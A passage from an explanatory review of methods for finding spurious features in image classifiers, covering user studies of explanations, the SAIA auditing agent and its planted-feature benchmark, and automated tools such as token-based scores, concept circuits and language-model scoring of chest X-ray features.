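| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations made lay people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. When the AI mistook a mole for a melanoma, the language model described the mole as having signs of melanoma, such as two halves that didn't match.

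Wrong advice had little effect on the doctors' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the doctors' expertise. But the doctors' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so their accuracy could not have fallen much. Medical students doing the same task deferred to the AI more often than the doctors did, which is better evidence for the role of expertise.

### What carries over to annotated concepts

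None of these studies tested a method like SECA. The TCAV users in the 2022 trial saw scores for concepts that researchers had chosen, and the SmoothGrad users saw saliency maps without names for the highlighted areas.

The finding about false alarms applies most directly to SECA, because the SECA experiments used SmoothGrad maps. Suppose a hospital's tag appears mainly on X-rays of young children, and a classifier recognises their age from the bones alone. If the maps mark the tag anyway, annotators will write "tag", and it will get a high typicality score for that age group. More annotators or a stricter significance test wouldn't remove this error. The spurious score would reveal it, because adding the tag to other X-rays would leave the predictions unchanged.

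The maps' failure to mark the blur carries over too, since annotators describe only what the maps mark.

SECA only partly shares TCAV's need for concepts chosen in advance. Its annotators use their own words, so a feature that nobody suspected can be tagged and get its own column if it appears in the sampled images and the maps mark it. An auditor who only queries suspected features loses this advantage.

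It is unknown whether an uninformed reader of the finished table would reject the classifier. The table might help, because it shows that a tag recurs across many images, which someone looking at one map at a time could miss. It might also make false alarms more convincing. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that words can be more persuasive than heatmaps, but the study tested fluent explanations of single predictions, which are very different from a list of concepts and scores.

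A more recent study with named concepts doesn't settle the question, because its participants knew what to look for, much like the informed group in the 2022 trial. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), people marked concepts that a classifier should not use. The instructions described the problem using the example of wolves and snow, and the researchers had added some possibly spurious concepts to one of the lists.

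## AI agents in place of human annotators

Checking a retrained classifier with SECA takes crowd workers another 42 hours, so some researchers have tried using AI agents instead. An agent is a language model that can write and run programs, look at the results and decide what to try next. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) introduces an agent called SAIA, which looks for features that raise or lower a classifier's score for a class.

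SAIA generates and edits pictures and records how the model's score changes, instead of using saliency maps. Lapuschkin and colleagues did much the same when they pasted a copyright tag onto a picture of a sports car. SAIA needs only the scores, so an outside auditor could use it.

### A teddy bear in a classroom

A run has five steps:

1. The agent usually starts with the photographs in a large collection that get the highest scores, and lists features that might explain them.
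2. It writes code to test each feature, for example by changing the colour of a suit in a photograph and comparing the scores.
3. It states its conclusion in a sentence.
4. A separate language model reads the conclusion and describes ten pictures that should score high and ten that should score low. All 20 contain the object, but only the first ten have the feature.
5. An image generator draws the pictures and the classifier scores them. If the two groups' average scores are too close, the agent receives the pictures and scores and starts again.

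Most runs end after two to four rounds. If no conclusion has passed after ten, SAIA returns the one that matched the scores best.

In one run, SAIA concluded that a teddy bear detector relied on educational settings. Li and colleagues' poster lists scores of 0.72, 0.78 and 0.41 for three pictures that should have scored high if that were true, and 0.47, 0.47 and 0.44 for three that should have scored low. Pictures of a child interacting with the bear scored highest, while classrooms without people scored only moderately. SAIA therefore narrowed its description to a child's interaction with the bear. Classrooms had looked important because they often contain children.

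The description of a suit detector changed in a similar way, from corporate settings to male wearers. Under the second description, the sample pictures expected to score high scored 0.65 to 0.75, and those expected to score low scored 0.17 to 0.27.

A wrong conclusion can still pass this check. If the image generator had put a child in every classroom and nowhere else, "educational settings" would have predicted the scores well.

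### 130 detectors with a planted feature

Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 detectors, each for one kind of object and with one planted feature. The features are of 18 types:

| What the detector prefers | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A colour | Red, green, blue, black, white | Red buses |
| A material | Wood, ceramic | Ceramic vases |
| A setting | Kitchen, living room, office, wilderness, city, beach | Birds on a beach |
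| A state of the object | One mixed type | Vases with flowers in them |
| A gender | Female, male | Aprons worn by women |
| An age | Young, old | Glasses worn by older people |

About 30 of the detectors have a gender or age preference that runs against the stereotype, such as ties worn by women.

The researchers did not train these detectors on biased photographs. They combined two existing models, one that scores the object and one that checks for the planted feature. If $O(x)$ is the object score for picture $x$, the detector's output is

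$$C(x) = \begin{cases} \text{a random number from 0 to 0.1} & \text{if the object is absent} \\ O(x) & \text{if the object and the feature are present} \\ (1-\alpha)\,O(x) & \text{if only the object is present} \end{cases}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how strong the reliance is. Suppose a bird on a beach scores 0.80. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the same bird in a forest would score 0.08, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ it would score 0.40.

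It is usually unclear whether a classifier uses a planted feature, and this construction removes that doubt. But it also makes the task easier, because each rule is a short phrase that a program can check. A trained classifier might instead use a dozen weak cues at once, or traces of image compression that have no name.

The main measure, the *predictiveness score*, works like SAIA's own check. A language model uses a description to predict which of 20 new pictures will score high, and the result is the share of correct predictions. Li and colleagues compared SAIA with three alternatives:

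- a method that describes the highest-scoring photographs without doing any experiments
- MAIA, an older agent that experiments but stops at its first conclusion, which Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*
- ten runs of a MAIA-style agent, keeping the conclusion with the best predictiveness score

SAIA beat all three at both strengths of reliance. Its score generally rose from round to round and approached the score of a correct description written by the researchers.

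SAIA has an advantage on this test because it keeps revising its conclusion until it passes nearly the same one. Running the older agent ten times and choosing the best result partly addresses this objection, since it gives that agent many attempts too. SAIA's lead was smaller when GPT-4 compared the descriptions with the correct one. For strong reliance, GPT-4 preferred SAIA's descriptions 59% to 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference.

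The instructions also helped the agent by stating that the detector was biased, listing kinds of bias to consider, including settings and demographics, and giving white dogs and surfboards on a beach as examples. SAIA was therefore in much the same position as the informed group in the trial by Adebayo and colleagues. Since every detector had a planted feature, the benchmark can't measure how often SAIA would report a fault in a sound classifier, which an auditor would need to know before acting on its reports.

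### When two features matter

Li and colleagues built ten more detectors with two planted features each. Five required both, such as a bench detector that prefers wooden benches on a beach. The other five gave a full score if either was present. The table shows the number of detectors for which each agent found neither feature, one or both:

| Agent and rule | Neither | One | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
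| SAIA, both required | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| MAIA, both required | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| SAIA, either suffices | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| MAIA, either suffices | 3 | 2 | 0 |

SAIA's success rate was 80% when both features were required and 20% when either was enough, though each figure comes from only five detectors. Li and colleagues suggest that the agent stops once it has found one feature, but this can't explain the three cases in which it found neither.

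A likelier reason is that changing one thing at a time doesn't work for such a rule. If a wooden bench stands on a beach, replacing the wood with metal leaves the score high because of the beach, and moving the bench to a city leaves it high because of the wood, so neither feature seems to matter. For the detector with this rule, SAIA reported a preference for "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings". Real classifiers may well have rules like this, since a network that has learned to use both water and grass could need only one of them.

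### Teachers in classrooms and pedestrians at crosswalks

Li and colleagues also ran SAIA on two widely used models. It reported that CLIP recognises teachers by classroom settings and scientists by traditional laboratories. For YOLOv8, which the researchers describe as trained to detect objects for autonomous driving, it reported a reliance on crosswalks for pedestrians and on certain viewing angles for bikers. They then collected real photographs with and without each feature to see whether the difference in scores remained:

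| Model and object | Generated pictures, with and without | Real photographs, with and without |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 and 0.17 | 0.25 and 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 and 0.16 | 0.21 and 0.17 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 and 0.21 | 0.21 and 0.20 |
| YOLOv8, biker | 0.35 and 0.32 | 0.18 and 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 and 0.33 | 0.49 and 0.07 |

The researchers call this strong support, which is fair for YOLOv8, where the differences are larger in the real photographs than in the generated ones. But people at a crosswalk may also be closer to the camera than people elsewhere, so YOLOv8 could be responding to their size. Editing the crosswalk out of the same photographs would be a better test. The differences for teachers and wine glasses shrank to 0.02 and 0.01 in the real photographs, so those findings may depend partly on the generated pictures.

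### What the generator draws and the agent expects

SAIA's experiments depend on the images it can generate. To test how it handles bad ones, Li and colleagues replaced half of its requests to the image generator with blank text, so the generator produced unrelated images. SAIA detected the problem in 80% of these cases and either changed its approach or ignored the images.

A bias in the image generator is harder to detect than a picture unrelated to the prompt. For the prompt "a person wearing a tie", the generator almost always drew a man. An agent that uses these pictures sees almost only men, so it has little reason to suspect that gender affects the classifier. Li and colleagues tested this with a tie detector that preferred men, controlling how often the generator drew men. SAIA found the right feature every time, but needed more rounds when the generator drew men more often.

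SAIA's predictiveness was lower for detectors with counter-stereotypical preferences, such as ties worn by women, although it improved over the rounds. Li and colleagues think that the language model's priors limit which features it proposes and may cause confirmation bias. The image generator could also explain part of the gap, since it rarely produces a woman in a tie unless the prompt specifies one.

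Li and colleagues expect SAIA to be less reliable for rare or unusual subjects, which the image generator may draw badly. This would be a serious problem for skin lesions, where dermatologists had to discard many altered images. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) reports the same dependence on the generator for a method that alters pictures without a language-model agent.

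SAIA ran on Claude Sonnet 3.5, which is several generations old. A newer model might reduce some of these weaknesses by proposing more features and designing better experiments, but nobody seems to have published a rerun of the benchmark with one. *SPELUNKA* (October 2026) also searches for unexpected associations without manual inspection. It uses automatic captions and a language model to find features that predict which images a model retrieves for a query. Like SECA's scores, this measures association, not causation.

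Ten rounds of SAIA cost about $3, so checking all 1,000 ImageNet classes would cost at most about $3,000. Each round takes 10 to 20 minutes.

### Automating only the naming or the counting

Other tools keep the saliency map, or something like it, and automate one part of the annotators' work. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, have software outline and name parts of each picture, such as a horse's mane. If $A$ is the saliency map and $M_i$ is a mask with a 1 for every pixel in part $i$ and a 0 elsewhere, the part's score is its average saliency:

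$$\bar{a}_i = \frac{\sum_{x,y} M_i(x,y)\,A(x,y)}{\sum_{x,y} M_i(x,y)}$$

Averaging these scores over many pictures gives a *Segment Attribution Table*. The table groups areas by name, so a watermark that appears in different corners of different pictures counts as one feature. Software that groups maps by the position of their bright areas could split the watermark into several features.

Hinns and Martens tested this on classifiers that separate horses from zebras, with watermarks on a varying share of the zebra pictures. The watermark stood out in the table once it was on about 15% of the training zebras, while accuracy barely depended on it until the share passed 25%. That would be sensitive enough for a feature as common as the PASCAL copyright tag. But the researchers had put "watermark" on the list of parts for the software to find. For their ImageNet classes, ChatGPT proposed the lists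 and the researchers edited them. An unlisted watermark would have had no row in the table, so the experiment shows that the method is good at validation but provides little evidence about exploration.

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, automate the counting. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches, 196 in this case, and can still make a prediction if one is missing. The software removes one patch at a time and records how far the confidence in the right class falls. If $\Delta_k$ is the fall for patch $k$, one of their two scores is

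$$\text{M-TSI} = \frac{\max_{k\ \text{outside the box}} \Delta_k}{\max_{k\ \text{inside the box}} \Delta_k}$$

People drew the box around the object. If the most influential patch outside the box lowers the confidence by 0.30 and the most influential patch inside lowers it by 0.10, the score is 0.30 / 0.10 = 3. A score above 1 suggests that the network relies on something outside the object.

The classes space bar, puck and ping-pong ball had the highest average scores for each of three networks on ImageNet pictures that all three classified correctly. This fits what Singla and Feizi found for space bars and what Neuhaus and colleagues found for pucks.

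Kang and colleagues still had to look through several hundred images to find out why scores were high. Some high scores came from people or watermarks, but others came from boxes that missed part of the object, which is an annotation error rather than a fault in the classifier. The method may also underestimate features that cover many patches. Removing one patch of sea leaves plenty more in the picture, so the classifier's confidence may hardly fall even if it relies on water.

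Chen, Li and Peng (2026) go further in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, using *concept circuits* to try to identify spurious features from statistics. They train a second network to imitate a vision transformer's internal calculations using features that people can often recognise. Software then looks for features that are strongly connected to a class but rarely active in pictures of it. For an ImageNet classifier, the software found graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, both of which Neuhaus and colleagues had already found with a human labeller.

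In a related experiment, Chen and colleagues switched off features in a bird classifier that were active for only one kind of background. This raised the classifier's accuracy on waterbirds photographed on land from 48% to 71% and lowered its accuracy on landbirds photographed on land from 98% to 95%.

However, a feature can be unintended and still appear in most pictures of the class. A duck classifier that relies on water would be strongly connected to a water feature that is active in nearly every duck picture, so the method would count water among the "causal" concepts. Chen and colleagues combined pictures from three collections to reduce this problem, but ducks are usually on water in any collection. People still have to work out what each feature represents by looking at the pictures that activate it most.

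Another approach uses software to extend human labels to more pictures. In *Beyond Local Explanations* (2025), which draws on SECA, people outlined parts in 15% of the bird and car pictures, and software transferred the labels to similar pictures. The software then searched for the smallest sets of parts that preserve at least 95% of the classifier's score when everything else is blurred. People choose the set of labels, so the method can't identify a feature they left out.

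### Whether an agent can decide what is acceptable

Li and colleagues write that SAIA is meant to reveal what a model relies on, and that practitioners should judge whether that reliance is harmful. Their findings show why the answer depends on how the model is used. A model that finds teachers by their classrooms might be good enough for a photo archive, since a teacher in a park looks like anyone else. But a car that detects pedestrians less reliably away from crosswalks is dangerous, because people also cross elsewhere.

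In a November 2026 experiment, Fel, Kowal and colleagues used a language model for part of this judgement. Their paper, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, studied a classifier for collapsed lungs. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which is visible on X-rays, so a classifier can learn to recognise the drain instead of the disease. To make this fault as strong as possible, the researchers trained the classifier on 1,152 X-rays in which every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and nobody else did.

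Fel and colleagues split the internal activity of an X-ray network into 12,288 features and kept the 120 that best separated the two classes. Claude Opus 5.5 described what each feature marked and scored it from 0 to 10 for how spurious it was. It scored 38 features 8 or higher, including chest drains, heart-monitor leads, printed text and the black strip at the edge of the image. The researchers then retrained the classifier with a penalty for relying on these features.

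The patients were divided into four groups by whether they had a collapsed lung and whether they had a drain. Before the repair, accuracy in the worst group was 33.3%. Training on balanced data raised it to 56.0%, and several versions of the repair based on the model's scores did at least as well, so the scores were good enough to be useful. But each group in the test had only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points, and 56.0% is not much better than guessing.

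People also made the most important decision, what counts as a spurious feature, before the model saw any features. The instructions defined a spurious feature as one that isn't evidence of a collapsed lung, and mentioned medical equipment. A drain is strong evidence that a patient has the condition. It is unintended because doctors want the classifier to find untreated patients, and nothing in the X-rays indicates that purpose. A model can apply such a rule to 120 features much faster than a radiologist, but somebody who knows how the hospital will use the classifier has to write the rule. Fel and colleagues did not report having radiologists score the same features, which would have shown how often the model misapplied the rule.

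Bender and colleagues also tried an automatic judge, which accepted or rejected each of their altered images by comparing the changed pixels with a mask of the right features. This saves labour but still relies on human judgement, because the mask already contains the decision about which features are right.

Reducing thousands of features to a short list also saves money. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports that MAIA cost about $65 to describe 100 neurons in one network and $116 for 100 in another, including repeat runs for the 10 to 20 neurons that got no description at first. At those prices, describing 12,288 features would cost roughly $8,000 to $14,000, and describing 120 would cost $78 to $139. *AnyBottle* (2026) calls MAIA impractical for thousands of concepts but affordable for a handful.

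### People and agents on the same task

No published study appears to have given people and an agent the same classifiers and compared the unintended features they found. In the closest comparison, Rott Shaham and colleagues had MAIA describe 300 neurons from three networks, and human experts described a random quarter of them by writing programs with the same tools. The researchers then measured how well each description predicted which new pictures would activate the neuron. MAIA, which ran on an older model (GPT-4V) than SAIA, often did about as well as the experts.

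This is encouraging for the naming part of an audit. But describing what activates a neuron is easier than finding a fault in a classifier, because the person or agent describing a neuron already knows where to look. The experts also had to work with tools designed for an agent, and might have done better with their own.

Rott Shaham and colleagues found that MAIA still needed human guidance because it was prone to confirmation bias and drew conclusions from too few pictures. Some practitioners in the bird study made the same mistakes. If people and agents fail in similar ways, having a person review an agent's report may catch fewer errors than hoped, especially if the reviewer sees only the pictures the agent chose.

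It would be fairly easy to compare practitioners and agents directly using the detectors that Li and colleagues built. Both could examine the same detectors, along with some that have no planted feature, without a list of likely biases. The results would show who finds more faults, who raises more false alarms, and whether a person working with an agent does better than either alone.
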